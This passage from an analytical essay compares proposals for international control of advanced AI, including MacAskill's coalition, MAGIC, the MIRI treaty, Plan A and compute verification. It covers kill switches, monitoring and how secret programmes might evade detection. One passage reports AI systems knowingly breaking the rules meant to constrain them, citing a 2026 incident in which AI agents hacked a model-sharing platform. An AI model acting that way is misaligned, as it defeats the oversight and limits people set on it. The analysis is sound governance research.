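Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that develops AGI, setting limits on what values the AI may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights, judging whether a country is in good standing, and amending the treaty. If countries bought all 23 points and every share carried a vote, two-thirds would be 66.7 points. The United States and all the other founders would have 67, just enough to pass a decision. The United States could also reach two-thirds without the other eight founders, since its 52 points and the later buyers' 23 make 75, so those eight could not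 block a decision unless others joined them.

Company shares change this result. If companies bought all 23 points, only 77 would carry votes, and a major decision would need two-thirds of those, or 51.3. The United States could then make every major decision alone. It could also do so at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23 points.

The draft is also unclear about whether the 10 points for countries in good standing carry votes. It ties votes to equity, but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. The table shows both possibilities.

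| Who holds the 23 points | Do countries in good standing vote? | Points that carry votes | US share of votes | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Half countries, half companies | Yes | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |

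These figures assume that the two-thirds threshold applies only to voting shares. If it applied to all equity, the United States would always need at least 14.7 more percentage points. The draft refers only to "vote share", which fits the first reading better.

The two versions of the plan also state the rule for major decisions differently. The summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), so the United States would always need five other founders, however many shares the companies held. The draft treaty mentions only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be a slip in a document MacAskill calls unfinished, but it removes the main check on American power. If the United States held two-thirds of the votes, it could amend the treaty, including the provisions on data centres and weights.

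Intelsat's 1964 rule required major decisions to have a vote total that exceeded the largest member's votes by a fixed margin, so COMSAT, the largest member, needed partners whatever its share was. In every case in the table, the same rule with a 12.5-point margin would stop the United States from taking major decisions alone.

### The case for a coalition of democracies

In Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the central idea is to give other countries influence over a few important decisions and leave the rest to the United States. MacAskill compares this with three alternatives. A purely American government project would restrain the United States less. Regulated private companies would be more likely to race one another, though they might innovate more. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate, but he thinks it would be less feasible and could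 deadlock in the Security Council.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes the more ambitious argument that the first project to build AGI might in effect become a world government. The project would decide what goals and rules its systems follow. If those systems then did AI research themselves, progress might become extremely fast, which many writers call an intelligence explosion. The project could soon have superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It might then be able to disarm other countries and prevent them from catching up. On this view, the project's voting rules would be something like a constitution for the world.

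If that is a real possibility, the project should not belong to a private company, whose chief executive or largest shareholders might end up in charge, or to a single country, whose government could turn authoritarian. In a coalition, each member has reason to fear the others and demand checks. MacAskill also thinks that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is probably safer than any single one.

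He stops at a coalition partly because including everyone else would add comparatively little representation. Moving from one ruler to the representatives of 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while expanding to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about 80 more. He also cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

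The calculation is a reasonable way to compare the range of moral views represented, but it does not measure consent. Most of the world's population would be left out, without having agreed to the arrangement. The survey also records what people say they would accept in their own country, which may be a poor guide to how their governments would vote in an international body.

The votes would be fixed because, under one person, one vote, a country might gain control after AGI by rapidly multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens. They would be weighted because equal votes for every country would give small ones far more power per person. The arrangement would be temporary, as Intelsat's first one was, and governments would have to agree on a permanent version within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. That deadline is much less reassuring than Intelsat's, because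 a member that already controlled superintelligence would have little need to compromise, whereas the American lead in satellites was likely to shrink during the negotiations.

### Would the United States sign?

MacAskill's proposal offers the United States several benefits. Other members would share the costs and contribute talented researchers, some of whom might not want to work for a purely American project. American researchers might also accept strict security more willingly if the project were international. Members that make chips or chipmaking machines could supply the project first and refuse to supply its rivals.

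Other countries could also put pressure on the United States. They could withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, close their markets to American AI or start a joint project of their own. He gives Airbus, the European aircraft maker, as an example of such a project. In an extreme case, some might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. He argues that these threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little.

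The founding members would not control one of the most important links in the supply chain they are supposed to secure. Forethought names two suppliers that the United States cannot currently replace, ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, but MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan could invest later as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps on favourable terms in return for building chip factories.

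Intelsat's history only partly supports the idea that the United States would share control of AGI. In the 1960s, the United States needed other countries as customers and partners. An international call has two ends, so foreign governments had to build or permit ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. The prestige it wanted also depended on their taking part. An American AGI project would need foreign chips and might benefit from foreign staff, but it could be useful without any foreign government's approval.

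Military use further weakens the comparison. The American armed forces had their own satellites, which Intelsat's rules did not cover. AGI could improve intelligence analysis, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research, and a developer could not easily separate the military version from the commercial one. If the project's rules covered military AI, the United States would be sharing control of military technology, which it never did through Intelsat. If the rules exempted it, any member could continue dangerous work by calling it military, as Euratom's rules allow.

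The potential gains from AGI are much larger than those from satellites, so even a small share might persuade an ally to join. Allies also have more bargaining power over chips than they had over satellites. Intelsat also shows that a few governments can move quickly when the strongest one wants an agreement. They signed the interim agreement only two years after Congress created COMSAT.

MacAskill thinks the United States would be more likely to join if its leaders believed that an intelligence explosion was coming, since the expected gains would then justify large concessions. But he thinks they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, in which case sharing the costs would be the stronger reason to join. Leaders who did expect an intelligence explosion could also be less willing to let anyone else hold a kill switch.

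### China and other outsiders

MacAskill assumes that the United States would refuse to accept China as a founder, but China could still join and buy equity. Even if China bought all 23 points and every country in good standing voted with it, together they would have 33 points, short of the 33.4 needed to block a major decision. The project could also refuse China membership or take away its good standing by a two-thirds vote.

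In return, China would have to stop its largest training runs while a project under American control built superintelligence. The United States, the country China most feared, would promise to respect its sovereignty, but that promise would be hardest to enforce after the project had succeeded. Cheap access to AI and a share of the profits might persuade a country that could not compete. But China is far closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites, and is more likely to continue on its own.

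MacAskill recognises that a coalition without China could lead to a race or a war. Forethought also warns that countries facing a possible world government might steal model weights, cut corners on safety or attack the project. In response, it proposes larger benefits and credible assurances, but it is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. At least some of the benefits can be provided in advance. Assurances about what a superintelligent project will do later are much harder to make credible, and the proposal offers little to support them beyond the promise itself.

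MacAskill presents the plan as his best guess and expects many of its details to be wrong. He worries that it would be slow and bureaucratic, that its form of government is untried, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. He calls the membership unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only arrangement for international control that the United States would accept.

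In the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might reject shared kill switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. The United States would then keep its own chips in a dispute, so the other founders could slow it down but not stop it. MacAskill also says he has become more hesitant about the proposal since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly mild, and that companies will have commercial reasons to make their systems follow human intentions. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, and Forethought does not currently plan to develop the proposal further.

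## A single world laboratory for advanced AI

MacAskill's project would give the United States about half the votes and exclude most of the world. An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), is closer to the 1946 design. It called for an institution, open to every country that signed its treaty, that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The signatories would impose a moratorium on advanced AI development outside the institution.

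The usual alternative was to let companies build their models and have outsiders audit the results. Hausenloy and colleagues thought audits would come too late, because a model might become dangerous during training. They wanted people who could watch every large training run from the start and abort it. That is a good argument for constant supervision, but inspectors stationed in a company's data centre could provide that too. The case for a monopoly rests more on removing competition, which gives companies a reason to continue doubtful training runs.

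### The MAGIC proposal

Only the laboratory would be allowed to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues also suggested a lower limit, above which national authorities would monitor and audit training runs. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a follow-up paper, described the higher limit as around the size of ChatGPT and proposed a stricter rule for the range between the two. A company could train a model in that range only if it gave a regulator positive evidence that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Work below the lower limit, such as on cancer detection systems, could continue as before.

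The ban would reach most companies through the cloud providers that rent them computing power. Each signatory would order providers on its territory to stop any training run above the limit, and the signatories would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues expected this to require no new domestic monitoring, since providers already track the size of their customers' jobs. This arrangement works less well where the provider is also the developer, as at Google, because the company would be policing itself. In the longer term, members would also keep a register of advanced chips. They would refuse chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that had not signed or did not comply.

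MAGIC's scientists would start with systems at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for designs that people could understand and whose abilities had known limits. They would move on to slightly more capable systems only after matching existing models with a provably safe design. If they could not prove safety, they would stop and wait for a scientific advance. Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that there was little evidence yet for such designs.

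The site would be among the most secure on Earth, and its sensitive computers would have no connection to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and risk prison for disclosing secrets. After leaving, they could not work on similar projects elsewhere. The site would have to be neutral, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Hausenloy and colleagues cited the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large secrets can last. The project hid its purpose from the public, but Soviet spies penetrated it, and MAGIC would deliberately employ people from rival countries.

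All signatories would share the benefits. MAGIC would begin with narrow scientific systems, such as successors to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and would pass on discoveries after checking them for danger. Supplying one more country with a discovery costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems might follow and earn large profits, which members would also divide. The proposal does not specify how to divide them or how members would vote.

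Miotti gave MAGIC more power over everyone else. It would set and revise the training limits, including the one that defines its own monopoly. It would also maintain a "kill switch", a system to detect an emergency, alert officials and quickly halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Governments would hold regular drills, for example by arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. States that stayed out would face export controls and sanctions, while members would get technical expertise from MAGIC.

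### What its authors concede

Hausenloy and colleagues listed limitations for each part of their design. Compute is easier to monitor than data or ideas because it requires physical chips, but it measures a model's abilities only indirectly, and a fixed limit allows more powerful models as algorithms improve. The proposed remedy is to lower the limit over time. For example, if algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to reserve the same abilities for the laboratory. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the ban and make forbidden training easier to hide. Hausenloy and colleagues accepted that a limit based on compute might eventually become unworkable.

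Centralisation might also slow safety research. Many independent groups would probably make faster progress, and researchers could use a central site's computers without moving there. The proposal therefore allows for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories with separate scientific leadership, although this would be less secure than a single laboratory.

Some safety research would also be dangerous to publish. A method for getting a large, opaque model's abilities from a smaller one might make systems safer at MAGIC, but outsiders could use it to make the largest models far more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. Companies working just below the limit might then miss results that could make their own models safer.

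Broad membership would make the moratorium more effective but give more people a chance to leak or steal the technology. As a compromise, every country could join the moratorium, but only a few people would take part in the most advanced research. MAGIC would select them for expertise from as many countries as possible, after checking for conflicts of interest and security risks. Member countries with no one in this group would have to trust it. A share of the medical discoveries would do little to reassure a government that suspected a rival of dominating the research.

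The proposal does not address political feasibility. Hausenloy and colleagues imagined that the United States and a few other countries would first impose national moratoriums and then turn them into a treaty. Miotti sketched a timetable in which most major AI powers would sign within a year of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, but no major power has adopted such a limit.

Hausenloy and colleagues' best precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It shows that a worldwide ban is possible. But manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and no country expected to gain military power by continuing to make the old chemicals. The protocol also did not need a sole authorised producer.

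### Later versions

Some later designs also limit the laboratory itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several. In a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory would have the sole right to train models using more than 10^23 FLOP, but even it could not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes sorting AI systems by risk. Governments could treat systems of negligible risk as they liked, and developers of systems with manageable risk would need a licence. Systems with very high but tolerable risk could exist only in an international laboratory. Nobody could build a system of unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards existed.

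The CIGI laboratory would have four companion bodies. A political council would set the risk limits, choose the laboratory's priorities and decide on enforcement. A scientific commission would estimate risks, an agency would write standards and monitor states, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. The laboratory could develop a reserved system only if the agency recommended it, the council authorised it and the likely benefits to the world justified it. Unlike MAGIC, this design would separate research from policing, which would give the laboratory less opportunity to enlarge its own monopoly.

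The CIGI monopoly could also grow or shrink. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, the laboratory might have almost nothing to do. If AI advanced quickly and nobody could reliably control it, many of the leading systems would have to move into the laboratory, which would itself refrain from training the most powerful ones.

This flexibility makes violations harder to recognise. Inspectors can in principle measure whether a training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, but they would have to judge the risk of a planned system before it exists. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to prompts can significantly alter the results of AI tests, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think current tests can certify a system as safe. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use the most cautious reasonable estimate when scientists disagree, but a company about to lose the right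 to build its next model would have a strong incentive to dispute that estimate.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and three co-authors, puts the laboratory later in the sequence. Countries would first pass laws meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions, including a laboratory called GUARD, a commission to set the rules and a tribunal to judge disputes. One reader compared the idea to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to win over the industry. A laboratory that depended on subscribers, though, would have a commercial reason to release models early.

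*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) dropped exclusion altogether. It argued that countries would lose far more by giving up advanced AI than by giving up warheads, because models with military uses could also cure diseases and create great wealth. A model is also almost free to copy, so a leading country could let its rival catch up at any time by sharing its best one. But the leading country might share an inferior model and keep its best one secret.

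The proposed solution is a joint laboratory that stays ahead of all others. It would merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investment into it. Each country would receive its own version of every model and about half the computing power for running them.

Neither country would have to close its other laboratories, and the plan would not require a worldwide moratorium. But the plan would solve the problem of trust only while the joint laboratory stayed ahead. Each government could run a secret programme that used everything its researchers had learned in the joint laboratory and added improvements. To divide computing power equally, each country would also need some way of counting the other's chips.

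| Laboratory | What only it may do | Limits on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Train models above 10^24 FLOP | It must prove a design safe before making it more capable |
| Joint AI Safety Laboratory | Train models above 10^23 FLOP | It may not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| CIGI's joint laboratory | Build and run very high-risk systems | It may not build systems of unacceptable risk |
| US–China laboratory | Nothing | None fixed in advance |

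### What could still be reserved in late 2026

Few organisations could have broken MAGIC's limit in 2023. Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that fewer than 100, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a leading model. The European Union's AI Act has since imposed extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times MAGIC's limit. The Act allows such models to be trained, whereas MAGIC would ban their training.

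Powerful models are now in wide use, and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are only months behind the leaders. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, notes that nobody can contain such a model once it is released, and that users can modify it to get around its safeguards. A new monopoly could therefore no longer keep the use of powerful AI, or the general knowledge of how to train it, to itself. It could still try to reserve the training of much larger models, which requires many scarce chips. Its compute limit would now have to be closer to MacAskill's 10^27 FLOP than to MAGIC's limit, which is a thousand times lower.

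A limit on training also covers less of the danger than it once did, because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that coding agents may already have begun an early stage of self-reinforcing improvement. A company that obeyed the limit could run thousands of copies of an existing model to search for better algorithms, then use them to train a more capable model without exceeding it. Scholefield and colleagues note disagreement over whether limits should also count the compute used to refine and run models. A monopoly on superintelligence would probably have to cover large-scale automated AI research. But that research uses the same chips and models as ordinary programming, so inspectors would have to check what the models were doing as well as how much compute they used.

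*A Narrow Path* proposed a rule against AIs improving other AIs. When a reader objected that this would be too unpopular, its authors replied that the rule applied only to systems found through mathematical optimisation, not to human-written code. Another reader pointed out that developers find nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, in this way. Developers now rely heavily on such systems to write code, so a strict rule would disrupt much of their work. Exempting routine programming, however, would let a good deal of automated research continue.

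### Existing laboratories and models

Hausenloy and colleagues did not say whether companies could keep selling models they had trained before the ban. If they could, MAGIC would open more than three years behind the companies, because its scientists would begin at about the level of GPT-4. Its scientists might be studying weaker systems than the public could download. If companies had to hand over their best models, MAGIC could start with the most advanced systems, but governments would have to take extremely valuable property from its owners and presumably compensate them.

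Customers who depend on these models would also need someone to maintain them. Miotti's kill switch could turn off a model that runs in its developer's data centres, but it would do little about downloaded copies, since officials would have to find and shut down every computer running one.

Controlling expertise would be another difficulty. In 1946 all the large atomic plants were in one country, but experience in training leading models is now spread among private companies in at least two rival countries. MAGIC could bind the researchers it hired with secrecy and non-compete agreements, but those it didn't hire could take their skills to a country outside the moratorium or to a secret programme.

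Using existing companies would be less disruptive. MacAskill's project would hire them as contractors. Ho and colleagues described an international safety research project that would have large computing resources of its own and get access to leading models through agreements with their developers. That project would not require confiscation or a ban, but it would leave the companies free to race one another.

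### Less racing, or one prize

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China: either country could lose, the rivalry could lead to war, and both could neglect safety until people lost control of AI. If nobody cheated, a single laboratory would reduce all three. Its managers could stop work without losing customers to a competitor, and scientists from several member countries would learn of a breakthrough at about the same time.

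The freedom to stop is valuable because AI systems already behave in ways their developers did not intend. Rendall and colleagues say that some systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, and cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that pauses after such an incident may fall behind its competitors, whereas MAGIC would have no lawful competitors.

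However, a cautious monopoly increases the reward for cheating. In an open race, a secret programme has to overtake several well-funded competitors before it gives a government a decisive advantage. Under a moratorium, it only has to continue from where the companies stopped, while the authorised laboratory waits for proof of safety. The US–China laboratory avoids this problem by staying at the frontier, but this means it cannot wait for proof of safety, because it protects its two owners only while it is the best. A laboratory could be cautious and stay ahead only if it began with a large lead or its members could reliably detect a secret programme.

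States would also have reason to fight for control of the laboratory. Whoever controlled its weights, computers and staff would have the most advanced AI and, because of the moratorium, no lawful competitor. The host government could seize the site, and other states could try to steal or destroy its work. Singapore could not defend it against a great power. The 1946 consultants expected other states to have about a year to respond to the seizure of a plant, but a thief with a copy of the weights could run the model at once on any suitable computers. Several laboratories in different countries, each with a copy of the model, would come closer to strategic balance, but thieves would have more places to steal it from.

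An attack is far from certain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over apparently harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival, and think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They consider an attack more likely if a rival's systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly. In a joint laboratory, both governments would see this happening, which might reassure a government that expected to share the results but alarm one that expected its partners to exclude it.

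*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that an international AI project would raise fewer concerns about legitimacy than a corporate or national one, especially if its members were democratically accountable and represented every region. China's government is not democratically accountable, but China is the main rival of the United States, and excluding it from the laboratory could worsen the race between them.

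The laboratory would be less tempting to seize if it, too, were forbidden to build the most dangerous systems, as it would be under Bilge's treaty and the CIGI scheme. The *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* from ControlAI, Miotti's campaign group, similarly oppose the development of superintelligence by any private person, company or government. But a laboratory under such a ban would have less to offer states that gave up their own programmes, and it could not stay ahead of a secret programme. Its members would have to rely on monitoring one another's chips and data centres, which they could also do without a joint laboratory.

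## Limits on AI enforced by rival states without a single laboratory

Since late 2025 several writers have proposed that rival states limit AI by monitoring one another, without giving one laboratory the sole right to develop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a draft treaty that would ban building superintelligence for now. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly and in public. A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would put most advanced chips under a shared body but let its member states halt dangerous work.

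| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Multi-sovereign deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may develop more powerful AI | Nobody, with narrow exceptions | Several companies, under a ceiling that rises over time | Facilities that the shared body supervises |
| Research | Bans work that makes general AI more capable | Companies publish it | The body supervises large-scale work |
| Who can stop a violator | Any member, by force as a last resort | The United States and China, by destroying each other's new data centres | The body, a minority of members, or a strong state alone |

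### The MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join later. Members would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. MAGIC would have reserved training above the same limit for its own laboratory. The MIRI ban would apply even to a joint laboratory, although Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored development project might be one condition for eventually lifting it.

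| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

A developer in the monitored range would have to show officials its code and data, and could use only training techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The draft therefore lets people keep using these models but limits how much further they can be trained.

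The treaty would also cover hardware. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, and move it to a declared facility or have it monitored in place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site.

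Members would ban or closely supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, greatly reduces the compute it needs, or improves AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute alone would fail as algorithms improved.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the coalition by consensus. A member accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, demand that the member give up hardware or call for sanctions. Given credible evidence that any country, member or not, was working towards superintelligence, a member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The member taking action would normally have to try sanctions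 first, publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended.

The council also has to approve, by consensus, any short-notice inspection of a suspected secret site. China and the United States could therefore each veto an inspection on their own territory. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Baruch wanted to remove this veto in 1946, and the draft deals with it roughly as Henry Wallace did then, by leaving each power free to respond on its own. That may be enough against a small country, but between the United States and China it would mean attacking a nuclear-armed rival on evidence that the council had not endorsed.

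The withdrawal rules are much stricter than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A departing member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, so it could not build up capacity lawfully and then leave with it. A departing great power might refuse, and only the threat of sanctions or attack would deter it.

Breakout time would also be short, because the chips would still exist and a government could quickly put them to forbidden use. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues rejected dismantling because the world would lose the use of existing AI, and because they think inspectors can monitor the chips.

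### Slow development in public

Plan A would slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives around 2040, instead of in about 2030 as the AI Futures Project otherwise expects. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says the United States and China would gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make more powerful systems safe.

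In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project described a plan in which each country would regulate its own companies. The companies would publish their training methods and live logs of activity in their research data centres, but conversations with customers would stay private. He thinks an auditor who visits once a month could miss a dangerous experiment or mistake it for harmless safety work, but that rival companies and foreign governments reading the logs would notice it quickly. Publication would also help other companies catch up, so that no single company or country had a large lead.

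The number of chips would keep growing under the agreement, so if it collapsed, the race would resume at a faster pace. To prevent this, each country would be able to destroy the other's new data centres. American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its new ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them with less risk of a world war. Plan A is meant to leave neither power with its new data centres if the agreement fails, unlike the strategic balance of 1946, which was meant to ensure that every power still had plants it could use.

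Kokotajlo accepted that Canada or Mongolia might refuse, but expected other countries to want the money and influence. The price could be high, because the host would have a site that two great powers might fight over.

Critics have focused on whether the threat of destruction would work. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's AI compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the agreement would therefore take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Other countries might have only hours to detect a violation and respond.

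Rival states might also choose not to respond to a violation. The expectation of retaliation discourages a government from starting a nuclear war. Under Plan A, a government would expect retaliation for punishing a violation, because the violator would destroy its data centres in return. Forethought adds that both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, or the violator could quickly rebuild. By then, these might make up most of the physical economy.

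China would have a further reason to hesitate. In 2040 it would have a little more than half as much compute as the United States, but if both countries destroyed their new data centres, it would be left with about a tenth as much. The violator might also keep any better algorithms it had discovered. A government would destroy its own country's data centres only if it was convinced that letting the violation continue was more dangerous, and a new president might not be convinced.

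Forethought suggests that governments could program reliable AI systems to destroy data centres as soon as they detected a violation. This would make punishment nearly as immediate and certain as Baruch wanted, but a false alarm could wreck two economies before anyone had checked it. Forethought also suggests that governments could stop building data centres and let algorithms improve slowly instead. If the agreement failed, the race would resume more slowly. Governments could also add chips later, which would be easier than persuading them to destroy chips they already had. But better algorithms are harder to keep from a secret project than chips are. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but would start with a limit on chips.

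Plan A is also vague about who would decide when to raise the ceiling and which published algorithms were too dangerous to use. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see and destroy one another's compute but contains no real decision procedures. Each power's ability to destroy the other's data centres gives both a reason to bargain, but it doesn't settle disagreements about whether a particular experiment is safe.

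### A shared body that its members can switch off

The multi-sovereign deterrence proposal is closer to an international monopoly. A new organisation would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few monitored sites and coordinate the development of safe AI there. Research using more than a certain amount of compute would require its supervision. This limit would fall as algorithms improved, giving the organisation control of more research.

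The organisation could punish a member by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could remotely switch off data centres or impose a pause even if the organisation objected. In an extreme case a single state could bomb a site, so the organisation would build sites in remote areas to limit casualties.

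With a low threshold, such as 30 per cent, a group of powerful countries could not protect a dangerous project by outvoting everyone else. But a 30 per cent minority could threaten to switch off data centres that other members depend on, perhaps to win a dispute unrelated to AI. The proposal allows a threshold above 50 per cent, which would reduce this danger but make it easier for a majority to protect its own project. Only states with suitable weapons could use the final safeguard, a military strike.

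France, Britain and the European Union could start the organisation without waiting for the leading AI powers, the United States and China. Until those two joined, however, it would control only a small part of the world's advanced compute and could not switch off data centres in either country.

### How states would detect forbidden work

All three designs rely on finding chips and checking what they are used for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because developers of advanced AI need it.

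| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Who received the chips | Usable now |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where the large data centres are | Usable now |
| Inspectors on site | Whether declared chips are present and what staff are doing | Usable now, but intrusive |
| Sensors and repeated calculations | Whether chips did the work their owner declared | Prototypes |
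| Controls built into chips | Whether a chip may run, and for what | Probably years away in a secure form |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Secret sites and research | Usable now, with uncertain coverage |

Chip records are useful because so few companies supply the industry. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and only ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Governments could compare several years of sales records with what owners declare. China's own chip industry is growing, so the United States would also need reliable Chinese records. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. This figure is a forecast, because no government has tried to count them all.

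Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their treaty's limit of 16 H100s is therefore far below what foreign governments could find from outside, and enforcing it depends on each member searching its own territory honestly.

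How much the missing chips matter depends on what a secret project could do with them. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan argues that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the agreement. Astral Codex Ten says it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who expects a small secret project to succeed within two years should expect today's largest companies to succeed within months. That is a good reason to worry about the present race, but it does not make the agreement easier to enforce. If small projects can advance that quickly, neither the MIRI draft nor Plan A would last long.

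Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods describes inspection visits, perhaps modelled on those of the START nuclear treaty, to count chips and check them for tampering. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic, or repeat a sample of the declared calculations and check that the results match. With 2025 algorithms, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, so restricting those connections could prevent large-scale training while still allowing ordinary use.

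Much of this equipment is still in development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system for repeating calculations on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo makes hardware and would profit from demand for such systems. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues cited a 2024 estimate that chip controls able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and said they knew of no significant progress since. Weaker versions might take only months. Astral Codex Ten expects Plan A's monitoring technology to take one or two years.

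The estimates for Plan A may be optimistic. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He also disputes the claim that the two governments would not need to trust each other, since each would still have to believe the other's first declaration of its chips and accept the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules of evidence.

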